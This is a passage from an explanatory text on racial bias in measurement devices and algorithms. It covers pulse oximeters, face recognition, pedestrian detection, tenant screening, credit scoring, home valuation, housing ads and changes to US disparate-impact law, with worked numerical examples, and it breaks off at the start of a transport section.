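A pulse oximeter clips onto a fingertip and estimates oxygen saturation, the percentage of haemoglobin in the blood that is carrying oxygen. It shines red and infrared light through the finger and measures how much gets through as the blood pulses. Benner, Goel and Rea (2026), in *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry*, set out the calculation:

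$$R = \frac{\Delta T_{\text{red}}/\bar{T}_{\text{red}}}{\Delta T_{\text{IR}}/\bar{T}_{\text{IR}}}, \qquad \text{reading} = C_1 - C_2 R .$$

Here $\Delta T$ is the change in transmitted light over a heartbeat and $\bar{T}$ is the average. The manufacturer chooses $C_1$ and $C_2$ by fitting $R$ to laboratory measurements of volunteers' arterial blood. The formula is a prediction rule with an accurate label, because the laboratory measures oxygen directly.

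Dividing by the average would cancel out the skin's effect if each light had a single wavelength, but the light-emitting diodes (LEDs) in commercial oximeters emit a band more than 20 nanometres wide. Melanin absorbs the shorter wavelengths more strongly, so the red light that reaches the blood contains a larger share of longer wavelengths, at which blood with and without oxygen absorbs more similar amounts of light. This lowers $R$ and raises the reading. With illustrative constants of 110 and 25, a drop in $R$ from 0.80 to 0.76 raises the reading from 90% to 91%.

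About 85% of the people in a typical calibration sample have light skin, so the constants suit them best. Benner and colleagues point out that changing the sample would only move the error, because an oximeter calibrated mostly on dark-skinned volunteers would read too low for people with light skin. They recommend single-wavelength light, such as a laser, and predict that it would cut missed cases of dangerously low oxygen by 83% for Black patients and 65% for white patients. These figures are rough, because they come from drawing a line through two group averages and extending it to skin with no melanin. *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements*, a pilot study, found almost no difference by pigmentation with a prototype laser oximeter, which supports the physical explanation.

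### Missed cases and average error

The dangerous error is a reassuring oximeter reading when a patient's oxygen is low, which doctors call occult hypoxaemia. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes* (Parr, Beech and colleagues, 2024) combined 15 studies that paired oximeter readings with arterial blood tests. Occult hypoxaemia appeared in 6.0% of the pairs from Black patients and 2.5% of those from white patients. The rates per patient were 9.5% and 6.4%. A widely cited 2020 study had reported a larger gap, 11.4% against 3.4%. Rates varied widely between the combined studies, all of which relied on self-reported race, an imperfect proxy for skin colour.

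In a British study, *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) measured skin colour directly. They tested five cheap oximeter models that the National Health Service had given to people with covid-19 to use at home, taking 11,018 paired measurements from 903 intensive-care patients. Among patients with the same blood oxygen, readings averaged 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for those with dark skin than for those with light skin.

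Even a small error in an oximeter reading can matter, because the health service told people to seek help at 94% or below. When the true oxygen level was 92% or lower, oximeters read above 94% in 1.2–26.9% of measurements for light skin and 7.6–62.2% for dark skin, depending on the model. False alarms were less common for dark skin. Poor circulation in critically ill patients may have exaggerated the gap, and the results may not apply to hospital-grade oximeters.

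The usual accuracy standard barely reflects a small difference in average error between light and dark skin. It combines the average error $\mu$ and the random spread $\sigma$ into one number, $\sqrt{\mu^2 + \sigma^2}$. Suppose the spread is 3 points for everyone, and the average error is zero for light skin and 1 point for dark skin. The combined errors are then 3.0 and 3.16. But if errors follow a bell curve, a patient whose true oxygen level is 92% will get a reading above 94% about 25% of the time with light skin and 37% with dark skin. Pooling the two groups would hide the difference even more. The current international standard requires testing on only 10 people and doesn't mention skin tone.

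### From the reading to the treatment

During the pandemic, many American hospitals used an oxygen level below 94% as the criterion for giving remdesivir and dexamethasone. Fawzy, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical Outcomes Associated With Overestimation of Oxygen Saturation by Pulse Oximetry*, examined 8,635 patients who had not appeared to need the drugs on admission. Compared with white patients, Black patients had 1.46 times the odds of qualifying by blood test while the oximeter showed 94% or more. Patients of any race whose need went unrecognised waited a median of 7.3 hours for treatment, compared with 6.5 hours for those whose need was recognised. They also had 2.4 times the odds of returning to hospital within 30 days, but were not significantly more likely to die. The study could include only people who had received a blood test, so it probably missed some of the worst delays.

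The racial gap in pulse oximeter accuracy is much better established than its total effect on health. *Analysis of Discrepancies Between Pulse Oximetry and Arterial Oxygen Saturation Measurements*, which covered 87,971 patients, found an association between death and low oxygen that oximeters had missed. But very ill patients may be more likely both to have misleading readings and to die, so the association doesn't show how many deaths the oximeters caused. In *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care*, Zhang, Jung and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effect of misreadings on mechanical ventilation from the effects of other differences between Black and white patients. They found that misreadings had a minimal effect on whether patients received ventilation and a larger effect on how long it lasted, though the size of the larger effect differed between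 their two databases.

The readings are also stored in hospital databases and used as inputs to clinical models. *Bias in vital signs* reported that a model could infer patients' ethnicity better from data that included oximeter readings (0.72 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) than from data that included arterial measurements (0.60). A model that predicts deterioration from such readings could therefore underestimate the risk for dark-skinned patients even if it is given no information about race.

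An oximeter can also distort the labels used to train an algorithm. Sleep clinics often count an interruption in breathing only if the patient's measured oxygen falls far enough. According to *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026), this method identified roughly 20% fewer of the interruptions visible in airflow for Black participants than for white participants. An algorithm trained on those counts would learn to underestimate the severity of sleep apnoea in Black patients.

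### The FDA's unfinished guidance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned in 2021 that skin pigmentation could affect pulse oximeter readings, and in January 2025 it issued draft guidance on testing the devices (FDA, *Pulse Oximeters*). The draft recommends testing on at least 150 participants with a range of skin tones. The FDA also proposed a label for oximeters that perform comparably across skin tones. In October 2026, the agency listed the final guidance among its second-tier priorities for the coming year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). It publishes documents on that list only if resources permit.

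Martin and colleagues think the draft is too lenient. It would accept a 1.5-point difference across a wide range of skin tones, about the largest gap they found among the home oximeters. Earlier voluntary guidance also had a limited effect. A study covered by Sleep Review found that 4.1% of the FDA's clearance summaries mentioned race, ethnicity or skin colour before the agency recommended diverse testing in 2013, and only 25% of those since 2016 did.

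Manufacturers now advertise better performance. *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor* (Pennic, 2026) reports that Philips received clearance in July 2026 for a sensor with an error of 1.6% "across diverse skin tones". That figure uses the combined standard, so buyers still need the rate of missed cases for each skin tone to know whether the gap has closed.

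### Gender Shades and the missing images

For cameras, the best-known evidence of a gap in training images is *Gender Shades*, a 2018 paper by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They assembled photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and tested how well commercial software from Microsoft, IBM and China's Face++ classified each person as male or female. The error rate was at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men, but between 20.8% and 34.7% for darker-skinned women. Lighter-skinned people made up about 80% of one standard set of test images and 86% of another, so software could have scored well on either while misclassifying many darker-skinned women.

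Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test after the companies updated their software. Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women fell from 20.8% to 1.5%, Face++'s from 34.5% to 4.1%, and IBM's from 34.7% to 17.0%. The photographs were the same, so poor exposure could not have caused most of the original gap, at least at Microsoft and Face++. These figures are now out of date, and they measure errors in guessing a person's sex, not in deciding whether two photographs show the same person.

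Medical imaging has similar gaps. Roxana Daneshjou and colleagues reported in 2022 that three skin-disease classifiers did worse on dark skin, and that further training on a small, diverse set of images closed the gap. But developers have to measure a gap before they can close it, and Khorsandi, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Bias in Burn Care* that almost no studies of burn-imaging software reported results separately for darker skin. Many of the studies had trained the software on mainly light-skinned patients.

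### Pedestrians

Cars with automatic braking or self-driving systems use cameras to detect people in the road. In 2019 Benjamin Wilson, Judy Hoffman and Jamie Morgenstern tested several detection models on American street scenes and found that a standard accuracy score was about five percentage points lower for darker-skinned pedestrians. The training images contained roughly 3.5 times as many lighter-skinned people as darker-skinned people. Neither time of day nor objects blocking the view explained the gap, and giving darker-skinned people more weight in training reduced it.

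Later research found weaker evidence of a gap by skin tone and stronger evidence of one by age. Xinyue Li and colleagues tested eight detectors on four sets of images. The first version of their paper, in 2023, reported a higher miss rate for dark-skinned people, which worsened in dim light, and its title described them as "at more risk on the street". The revised version emphasised age instead, with a miss rate about 20% higher for children than for adults, and no longer presented skin tone as a main finding. It also reported a significant gap between men and women at night. Only 3,513 people had skin-tone labels, compared with 20,115 for age, because skin is hard to judge in a small, distant figure. There may still be a modest skin-tone gap, but the evidence doesn't establish one across current detectors.

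None of these studies tested complete cars, which may also use radar or laser sensors. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group, tested three car models at night and published the results in January 2025. When the adult dummy wore reflective strips, a Honda and a Mazda hit it in more than 80% of runs, while a Subaru avoided it in all but one. The test did not vary skin tone, but it shows that clothing and lighting can make a large difference to whether a car avoids a pedestrian. More photographs of children would probably narrow the detection gap between children and adults, though a child also occupies fewer pixels than an adult at the same distance.

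### Face matching

Police use face matching in two ways. A retrospective search compares an image from a crime scene with a database of photographs, and live face recognition compares people walking past a camera with a watchlist. The software gives each pair of faces a similarity score and reports a possible match if the score exceeds a threshold.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 face-recognition algorithms in 2019 using 18 million photographs. In many of them, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for some groups as for others. False-match rates were high for people from East Asia and from East and West Africa even in good-quality application photographs, so poor exposure was not the main cause. Several algorithms from China had low false-match rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that training images matter. Missed matches varied less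 between groups, but in photographs from hurried border checks they were more common for people born in Africa and the Caribbean, probably in part because of lighting and exposure. Some of the most accurate algorithms for searching databases had no measurable racial gap in false matches.

The latest official British results show that racial gaps in false matches depend heavily on the facial recognition algorithm and its setting. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory tested the live system used by the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. At a threshold of 0.6 and with 10,000 people on the watchlist, the system falsely flagged about one passer-by in 6,000, with no statistically significant difference by race. False matches were so rare, however, that the test could have missed a moderate gap. Below 0.6, the system falsely flagged Black people more often.

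In December 2025 the Home Office published the laboratory's test of a different algorithm, used for retrospective searches of the Police National Database. At a low threshold, searches for people who were not in the database produced a false match for 0.04% of white subjects, 4.0% of Asian subjects and 5.5% of Black subjects. The rate for Black women was 9.9%. According to The Guardian, police leaders had raised the threshold to reduce the bias but reversed the decision after the share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. The Home Office said it had bought a replacement that could run without significant bias and planned to test it in operation in 2026.

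### How thresholds and watchlists produce wrongful stops

False matches mostly occur between people of the same race and sex. If $n_g$ is the number of people from group $g$ on a watchlist and $f_g(t)$ is the chance that two different people from that group match at threshold $t$, a passer-by from the group who is not on the list triggers a false alert with probability

$$P_g \approx n_g\, f_g(t).$$

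Suppose 20,000 Black people and 80,000 white people, none of them on the list, walk past a camera. At the high threshold, the chance of a false match per comparison is 1 in 50 million for both groups. At the low threshold, it is 1 in 10 million for white people and 1 in 2.5 million for Black people.

| Threshold | Black / white people on watchlist | False alerts, Black people | False alerts, white people | Risk for a Black passer-by relative to a white one |
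|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5,000 / 5,000 | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| Low | 5,000 / 5,000 | 40 | 40 | 4 |
| High | 8,000 / 2,000 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 4 |

Lowering the matcher's threshold makes it four times as likely to falsely flag a Black passer-by as a white one. Changing the watchlist has the same effect, although the matcher is equally accurate for both groups.

Even rare errors can make up a large share of alerts, because few passers-by are on the list. If 20 listed people also walk past and the system recognises 18 of them at the high threshold, 10 of the 28 alerts in the first row are wrong. At the low threshold it might recognise 19 of them, but 80 of the 99 alerts would be wrong. Officers who act on a false alert without checking the face themselves will stop the wrong person.

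The Metropolitan Police's actual figures are far better. In the year to September 2025, its cameras scanned about 3.1 million faces and produced 2,077 alerts, of which 10 were false. Eight of those 10 involved Black people. Ten cases is a small sample, but if 40% of the people scanned were Black and everyone faced the same risk of a false alert, eight or more of the 10 would involve Black people only about 1% of the time. The matcher might be less accurate for Black people, or the watchlists might contain more Black faces, but we can't tell which from the totals alone.

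Retrospective searches can lead to worse mistakes, because officers may treat a suggested match as evidence. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in January 2020 after software matched a poor-quality image of a shoplifter to his old driving-licence photograph. They held him for about 30 hours. A 2024 settlement bars the city's police from arresting someone based on a face match alone.

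Better algorithms and higher thresholds can remove most false matches, but not the effects of an unequal watchlist. Suppose police build a watchlist from records like those of groups A and B, who offended equally often but had 60% and 30% of their offences recorded. Even if the matcher identified everyone correctly, offenders from group A would be twice as likely to be on the list, and so twice as likely to be stopped when they passed a camera. Adding more photographs of group A to the training data would not change this.

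## Housing: how neutral records carry race into screening, lending and advertising

Housing records, like police records, can reflect racial inequality even when every entry is correct. For decades, American institutions decided who could buy a home and where, and those decisions still affect how often people of different races miss a card payment or face an eviction filing, and how much their homes sell for. US law forbids landlords and lenders to discriminate by race, so their algorithms rarely include it, and most of the dispute is about the other features they use.

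### What redlining left in the files

In the 1930s the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, a federal agency, graded neighbourhoods in more than 200 cities for lending risk and coloured the lowest grade red on its maps. Its surveyors counted Black residents against an area. The Federal Housing Administration, which insured mortgages, did the same and probably mattered more, since lenders offered better terms on loans it insured. Redlining now means denying credit to a neighbourhood because of who lives there. Congress banned racial discrimination in housing in 1968 and in credit generally in 1976.

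Economists disagree about how much damage the maps did. Daniel Aaronson, Daniel Hartley and Bhashkar Mazumder compared areas on either side of the maps' boundaries and found that a lower grade reduced home ownership and house values for decades. Price Fishback and colleagues estimated that racial bias in drawing the maps explains at most a fifth of the concentration of Black households in the red zones, because earlier discrimination had already pushed most of them into poor districts. Either way, someone building an algorithm today inherits much the same data.

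One inherited disparity is the gap in home ownership between Black and white Americans, which was 30 percentage points in 2022, wider than in 1960, according to Rouzer (2026) in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Mortgage payments appear in credit files and help to build a good score, but most landlords don't report rent, so a tenant can pay on time for 20 years with little benefit to their score. Families who never owned a home also tend to have less wealth, so an unexpected bill is more likely to make them miss a payment.

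Eviction records also overrepresent Black renters. Peter Hepburn, Renee Louis and Matthew Desmond found that Black people made up about 20% of adult renters in the counties they studied, but 33% of people named in eviction filings. A filing only shows that a landlord went to court. Some landlords file repeatedly against the same tenant to collect late rent, and the record can remain even if the tenant pays or wins.

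Property values reflect the same history. A 2018 Brookings Institution study by Andre Perry and colleagues estimated that homes in majority-Black neighbourhoods sold for 23% less than similar homes in comparable areas with few Black residents. Critics at the American Enterprise Institute replied that differences in residents' income and credit explain most of this gap. The size of the penalty is therefore uncertain, but a postcode still reveals a good deal about race.

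### Why deleting race leaves most of its effect

Suppose two equally large groups of tenants, P and Q, fall behind on rent equally often, but landlords file for eviction against 12% of P and 6% of Q. A screening company trains an algorithm to predict filings. If the algorithm had data on each applicant's group, it would score P at 12% and Q at 6%, so the company removes group membership from the data.

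It keeps other facts, such as whether the applicant lives in certain postcodes, has never had a mortgage or has borrowed from a particular kind of lender. Assume that each fact is true of 70% of P and 30% of Q, that the facts are independent within each group, and that they reveal nothing about filings except through group membership. An applicant for whom one fact is true has a 70% chance of belonging to P. If three are true, the chance is

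$$\frac{0.7^3}{0.7^3 + 0.3^3} = \frac{0.343}{0.370} = 93\% ,$$

and the algorithm's score is $0.93 \times 12\% + 0.07 \times 6\%$, or 11.6%. It has nearly recovered the score it would have given if it had known the applicant's group.

| Features available to the algorithm | Gap between the groups' average scores (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Group membership | 6.0 |
| One fact | 1.0 |
| Three facts | 2.2 |
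| Nine facts | 4.2 |
| Ten facts | 4.4 |

With ten weak proxies, 73% of the original gap returns. Removing any one of them barely reduces the gap, so an auditor who looks for a single suspicious feature will probably miss the problem. Ten real features would be less informative because they overlap, but commercial models may use hundreds.

In 2011, Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor proposed including race while fitting the model, then scoring every applicant as if they had the same average value for race. This keeps the other features from standing in for race. In the example, everyone would score 9%, which is right because the groups are equally reliable. But the method requires data on race, and outside mortgage lending US rules mostly stop lenders from asking for it. It also doesn't remove bias that a feature carries for other reasons. A person's past eviction filings would still count against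 them, even if the landlord had filed unfairly.

### Tenant screening and SafeRent

A tenant-screening company combines an applicant's credit history with court records and often reduces them to a score and a recommendation to accept or decline, which may be nearly all the landlord sees. When Carmen Arroyo asked to move her severely disabled son into her Connecticut apartment in 2016, a screening product called CrimSAFE flagged a disqualifying criminal record for the manager but gave no details. The record was of a shoplifting charge from before the accident that disabled him, and the authorities later dropped the charge.

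Mary Louis, a Black security guard in Massachusetts, was turned down for an apartment in 2021 because of a low SafeRent score, although she had paid her rent on time for more than 15 years. The management company told her it did not accept appeals and could not override the result. Louis also had a housing voucher, a public subsidy paid directly to the landlord. According to Cohen Milstein, a law firm that represented her, vouchers cover more than 73% of the rent on average, but SafeRent's algorithm ignored them. If the rent were $2,000, a tenant with an average voucher would owe about $540 a month. A credit history full of unrelated debts is a poor guide to whether the tenant will pay that share, although a landlord may also worry about damage or other costs that a voucher doesn't cover.

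Louis and other applicants sued in 2022, arguing that the score disproportionately excluded Black and Hispanic voucher holders, whose credit histories were weaker on average, and that it broke a Massachusetts law protecting people who receive housing assistance. SafeRent replied that it only supplied reports and that landlords made the decisions. As Fortune (2024) reported, the Justice Department supported the tenants on this point, and the judge refused to dismiss the claims. In the Arroyo case, however, a federal judge in Connecticut had rejected the racial discrimination claim against CrimSAFE's maker, the company that became SafeRent, after a trial. The judge ruled that way in 2023 partly because landlords chose which records would disqualify people.

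SafeRent settled for $2.275 million without admitting wrongdoing, and the court approved the deal in November 2024. For five years, SafeRent cannot give landlords a score or a score-based recommendation for applicants with vouchers. Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent's $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024) adds that landlords who request a score must certify that the applicant doesn't have a voucher. An outside expert acceptable to the plaintiffs must validate any replacement score. These terms deal well with the score's omission of vouchers, but they don't help Black or Hispanic renters without vouchers, whom SafeRent can still score from the same credit histories. No court decided whether the score was discriminatory.

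### Mortgage denials and the missing credit scores

The Markup examined more than two million applications for conventional home-purchase mortgages from 2019. It compared applicants who were alike on 17 factors, including income, debts and loan size. Compared with similar white applicants, lenders were 80% more likely to deny Black applicants, 70% more likely to deny Native American applicants, 50% more likely to deny Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, and 40% more likely to deny Latino applicants. For example, if lenders denied 5% of white applicants, an 80% higher rate would mean denying 9% of similar Black applicants.

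Lenders' trade associations objected that the analysis left out credit scores. The objection is a good one, although the journalists could not have included the scores, because the government removes them from the public data to protect privacy. Neil Bhutta, Aurel Hizmo and Daniel Ringo, economists at the Federal Reserve, had access to the confidential data. After they accounted for credit scores and other risk factors, the gaps in denial rates shrank to one or two percentage points, and factors they could not observe explained at least part of the rest. Their study is better evidence than the journalists' analysis on whether lenders treat applicants with the same file differently, and it suggests that lenders seldom did so in 2018 and 2019.

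Controlling for the credit score also assumes that it measures everyone's risk equally well. If mortgage payments count towards a score but rent doesn't, a renter and a homeowner who are equally reliable can have different scores. A study that compares only people with equal scores will not detect this. Fannie Mae, a government-backed company that buys mortgages from lenders, partly addressed the problem in 2021, when its underwriting software began to give credit for rent payments that appear in applicants' bank records.

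### Thin files make scores noisier

Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson studied this problem in *How Costly Is Noise?* (2021), using credit records for about 50 million Americans. Credit scores predicted default about 5% less accurately for minority borrowers than for others, and about 10% less accurately for people in the bottom fifth by income than for richer people. Many of these borrowers had thin files, with few accounts or a short history. Fitting a separate model for each group made little difference because the files still lacked the missing information.

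Noise can hurt a group even if its members are no riskier on average. Suppose applicants' ability to repay has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 in two groups, and lenders see it only through a signal $s$ with random error. The best prediction is

$$\hat{q} = 50 + k(s - 50), \qquad k = \frac{10^2}{10^2 + \sigma^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the error. With thick files and $\sigma = 5$, $k$ is 0.8. With thin files and $\sigma = 10$, $k$ is 0.5, so the lender pulls every prediction closer to the average.

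If lenders approve anyone whose prediction is above 55, an applicant with a true ability of 60 has a 77% chance of approval with a thick file and a 50% chance with a thin one. A weaker applicant, with a true ability of 50, has a slightly better chance with a thin file (16%, against 11% with a thick one), because noise sometimes pushes their prediction above 55. Lenders approve 29% of people with thick files and 24% of those with thin ones. The predictions are calibrated in both groups, so a calibration test would not detect a problem.

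The effect depends on how strict lenders are. With a threshold of 45, they would approve more people with thin files than with thick ones. Blattner and Nelson therefore estimated a model of the actual mortgage market and found that making scores equally precise would close about half the gap in approval rates. A refused applicant also loses the chance to build a longer file by repaying the loan. This is the selective-labels problem again, and it helps keep thin files thin. Rent and bank-account data could make the scores more precise, but both can also reflect discrimination.

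### Automated valuations

Lenders also need to know what a home is worth, which automated valuation models estimate from nearby sales and features such as floor area and age. Freddie Mac, Fannie Mae's main counterpart, reported in 2021 that human appraisals came in below the agreed price for 12.5% of homes in mostly Black areas and 7.4% in mostly white ones. A low valuation can force the buyer to find more cash or abandon the purchase.

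A valuation algorithm isn't given the owner's family photographs, but it is trained to predict past sale prices. If buyers have long paid less for homes in Black neighbourhoods because of who lives there, an accurate model will predict that they will continue to. The Urban Institute also found larger percentage errors in majority-Black neighbourhoods. Lower home prices explain some of this, since a $15,000 error is 5% of a $300,000 home and 10% of a $150,000 one. The gap remained in a later Urban Institute study that used more complex models and richer data on the condition of homes.

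Larger errors can be overestimates as well as underestimates, and an estimate that is too high can leave a buyer owing more than the home is worth. A federal rule adopted in 2024 and effective in October 2025 requires mortgage lenders to have quality controls for these valuation models, including controls designed to ensure compliance with anti-discrimination law.

### How an advert finds a skewed audience

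People can't apply for a home they never hear about. Social media platforms auction each opportunity to show an advert, and the highest bid doesn't always win. Facebook's auction roughly ranks adverts by

$$\text{total value} = \text{bid} \times \text{predicted response rate} + \text{quality}.$$

Suppose a landlord bids $1 per click and asks Facebook to show an advert to every adult in a city. The algorithm predicts that 1.2% of white users and 1.0% of Black users will click, perhaps because similar adverts drew slightly more clicks from white users in the past. Ignoring advert quality, showing the advert is worth 1.2 cents for a white user and 1.0 cents for a Black user. If the best competing advert is equally likely to be worth any amount from 0.8 to 1.4 cents, the landlord wins 67% of auctions for white users and 33% for Black users. The advert therefore wins twice as often for white users,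 even though the predicted click rates differ only slightly and the landlord didn't target anyone by race.

In *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues bought Facebook adverts with identical target audiences and budgets to test whether Facebook would still show them to different racial mixes of people. Facebook reported where viewers lived but not their race, so the researchers used North Carolina's voter records, which list race, to build audiences of white voters from some parts of the state and Black voters from others. They could then infer viewers' race from their location. They also swapped the regions to check that location was not causing the result.

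The housing adverts varied in whether the property was for rent or sale and whether it looked cheap or luxurious. The audience was more than 72% Black for some adverts and about 51% Black for others. The skew was larger for job adverts. Those for lumber work reached an audience that was 72% white and 90% male, while those for taxi jobs reached one that was 75% Black.

In another test, Ali and colleagues made images so transparent that people saw a blank space, although software could still read them. The audiences for these adverts were skewed much like those for the visible versions. Users could not have been reacting to images they couldn't see, so Facebook's algorithm must have been predicting the audience from the image itself. The housing experiments don't show exactly which part of the auction caused the skew, since competition from other advertisers also affects who sees an advert.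 They also don't show how many people missed a home because of the skew.

### Meta's correction and what it cost

In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta, Facebook's owner, under the Fair Housing Act, the 1968 law against housing discrimination. The department objected to tools that let advertisers select audiences by protected traits, to a "lookalike" tool that found users resembling an advertiser's existing customers, and to the algorithm that chose which users saw an advert. Meta settled the same day without admitting wrongdoing. It paid $115,054, the maximum civil penalty under the Act, dropped the lookalike tool for housing adverts, and agreed to change how it delivered them.

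Its Variance Reduction System, introduced in January 2023, compares the people who have seen a housing advert with everyone the advertiser asked to reach. It estimates race from surnames and neighbourhoods and adds random noise to protect individuals. The difference between the two audiences is

$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_g |e_g - d_g| ,$$

where $e_g$ is group $g$'s share of the eligible audience and $d_g$ is its share of the times Meta actually showed the advert. If the eligible audience is 60% white and 40% Black but the shares shown are 45% and 55%, the variance is 15%. Meta then adjusts the advert's effective bid in later auctions to bring the shares closer together. By the end of 2023, it had to keep the variance at or below 10% in 81.0% of housing adverts for estimated race and in 91.7% for sex. An outside reviewer, Guidehouse, found that Meta was meeting its targets.

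Basileal Imana and colleagues tested the system with real adverts and agreed in 2025 that it reduced the variance. It also raised the cost of reaching each person, so the same budget reached fewer people. The settlement's target is based on how often Meta shows an advert, so Meta can meet it by showing the advert repeatedly to a few Black users, without telling many of them about the home. Imana and colleagues proposed a simpler method that reached more people in every group at lower cost. The settlement was still an improvement on leaving delivery alone. Its terms were due to expire on 27 June 2026.

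### Disparate impact and the search for a better model

These systems can produce racial disparities without a prejudiced designer, so disparate impact law matters a great deal for them. In 2015 the Supreme Court confirmed that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims, but required plaintiffs to show that a specific policy caused the disparity. Courts typically ask first whether a policy disproportionately harms a protected group, then whether the defendant has a legitimate need for it. If so, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory policy would serve the same purpose. The details vary between courts, as Nixon Peabody's *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations* (2026) explains. Despite that title, the housing department has only proposed rescinding the regulations.

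For an algorithm, the last step becomes a search for another model. Developers can train many versions, dropping or limiting some features each time, or change the objective to

$$\text{prediction error} + \lambda \times \text{gap between groups}.$$

A larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on closing the gap. Suppose a lender's first model approves 80% of white applicants and 60% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.75. A second version predicts default almost as well and approves 78% of white applicants and 66% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.85. Neither model uses race to score anyone, but the developer needs real or estimated data on race to compare them.

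It is hard to decide what counts as "almost as well." Upstart, an online lender, agreed in 2020 to let a civil rights law firm examine its model. The firm found a version with smaller racial disparities, but by the final report in 2024 the two sides had reached an impasse over whether its loss of accuracy was acceptable. Benjamin Laufer, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas have also pointed out that a version that looks fairer on past data may be no fairer with new applicants. Neither problem justifies keeping the first model without looking for a better one, but both are reasons to test alternatives on fresh data.

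### The federal retreat of 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 directed federal agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their rules and enforcement. By the end of that year, the Justice Department had removed disparate-impact liability from its Title VI regulations, which cover federally funded programmes. The Federal Housing Finance Agency, which regulates Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, repealed its fair lending regulation effective 9 March 2026, according to its *Fair Lending, Fair Housing, and Equitable Housing Finance Plans* (2026).

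The largest change concerns the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which covers every kind of lending. Since 1977 its main regulation had said that Congress intended an "effects test". In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule that removed this statement and said the Act does not recognise disparate impact. The bureau had received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). It had stopped using disparate impact in its own supervision and enforcement before the rule took effect on 21 July.

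Two lawsuits challenge the rule, which remains in force in late 2026. Fair housing groups filed the first in Washington in May but did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that written arguments in that case will continue into January 2027. The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed the second in Boston on 29 October.

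The Fair Housing Act has changed less. In January 2026 the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed to delete its disparate-impact regulation and leave the standard to the courts. In August, HUD (2026) also proposed to remove disparate impact from its Title VI rules, with comments due by 9 October. Even if both repeals become final, the 2015 Supreme Court decision will still let tenants and borrowers bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. The Act also covers mortgages, so mortgage lenders can still face disparate-impact claims that may no longer be available against car-loan companies.

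But a legal right is less useful without an agency to investigate. HUD has told its staff to prioritize intentional discrimination, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). Lehman argues in *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* (2026) that HUD's repeal would leave the protections in place but make them harder to enforce. This seems especially true for algorithms, since a rejected tenant rarely has the data to show how a score affects thousands of other people.

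By contrast, 14 state attorneys general promised in September to keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). New Jersey adopted its own disparate-impact rule, which the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down.

### Whether the law should require intent

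The government's argument rests partly on the wording of the statutes. The Supreme Court held in 2001 that Title VI itself prohibits only intentional discrimination, so HUD has a strong case that its Title VI rules go too far. The argument about lending is more open to dispute. Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B* (2026) reports the bureau's argument that the Court has not found disparate impact in every anti-discrimination law. The credit statute lacks the phrases about effects that the Court relied on in housing and employment cases. Opponents answer that Congress, courts and regulators had accepted the effects test for about 50 years.

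HUD also argues that the doctrine encourages the racial discrimination it is supposed to prevent. An organisation can't know whether it is at risk unless it counts outcomes by race, and then the safest response may be to adjust those outcomes until they look equal. Romero (2026) reports in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* that the association makes a similar complaint about that rule. This is a reasonable worry about cautious companies, which may change a sound policy just to avoid a lawsuit. It is a less accurate description of the legal test, because a lender should win despite a disparity if its model is justified and there is no comparable alternative.

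A lender choosing between two models that ignore race applies the same rule to every applicant, unlike one that adds points to Black applicants' scores. But the developer considered the models' overall results by race when choosing between them, and courts have not settled whether that counts as intentional discrimination. If they decide it does, searching for less discriminatory models could itself become a legal risk.

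The CFPB expects its rule to reduce lenders' compliance burden and legal exposure but lacks the data to estimate by how much, according to GAO, the congressional audit office. Supporters of the doctrine also have no good estimate of how many loans or tenancies it has helped people get.

The new lending rule keeps one protection against proxies. A lender that deliberately uses a neutral criterion to stand in for race still commits intentional discrimination (Financial Services Perspectives, 2026). This would cover a lender that chose a postcode in order to exclude Black borrowers, but not the company in the example with groups P and Q, which deleted group membership, kept ten ordinary facts and unintentionally restored most of the gap.

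## Transport: travel data that miss people, and the services, prices and stops built on them

Low property values in Black neighbourhoods also influenced where the United States built its highways. Those roads, planned without machine learning, still affect who drives, who depends on a bus and who stays at home. Transport agencies and companies now record people's journeys and use the records to plan services, set prices and choose which vehicles to stop.

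### Highway routes through Black neighbourhoods

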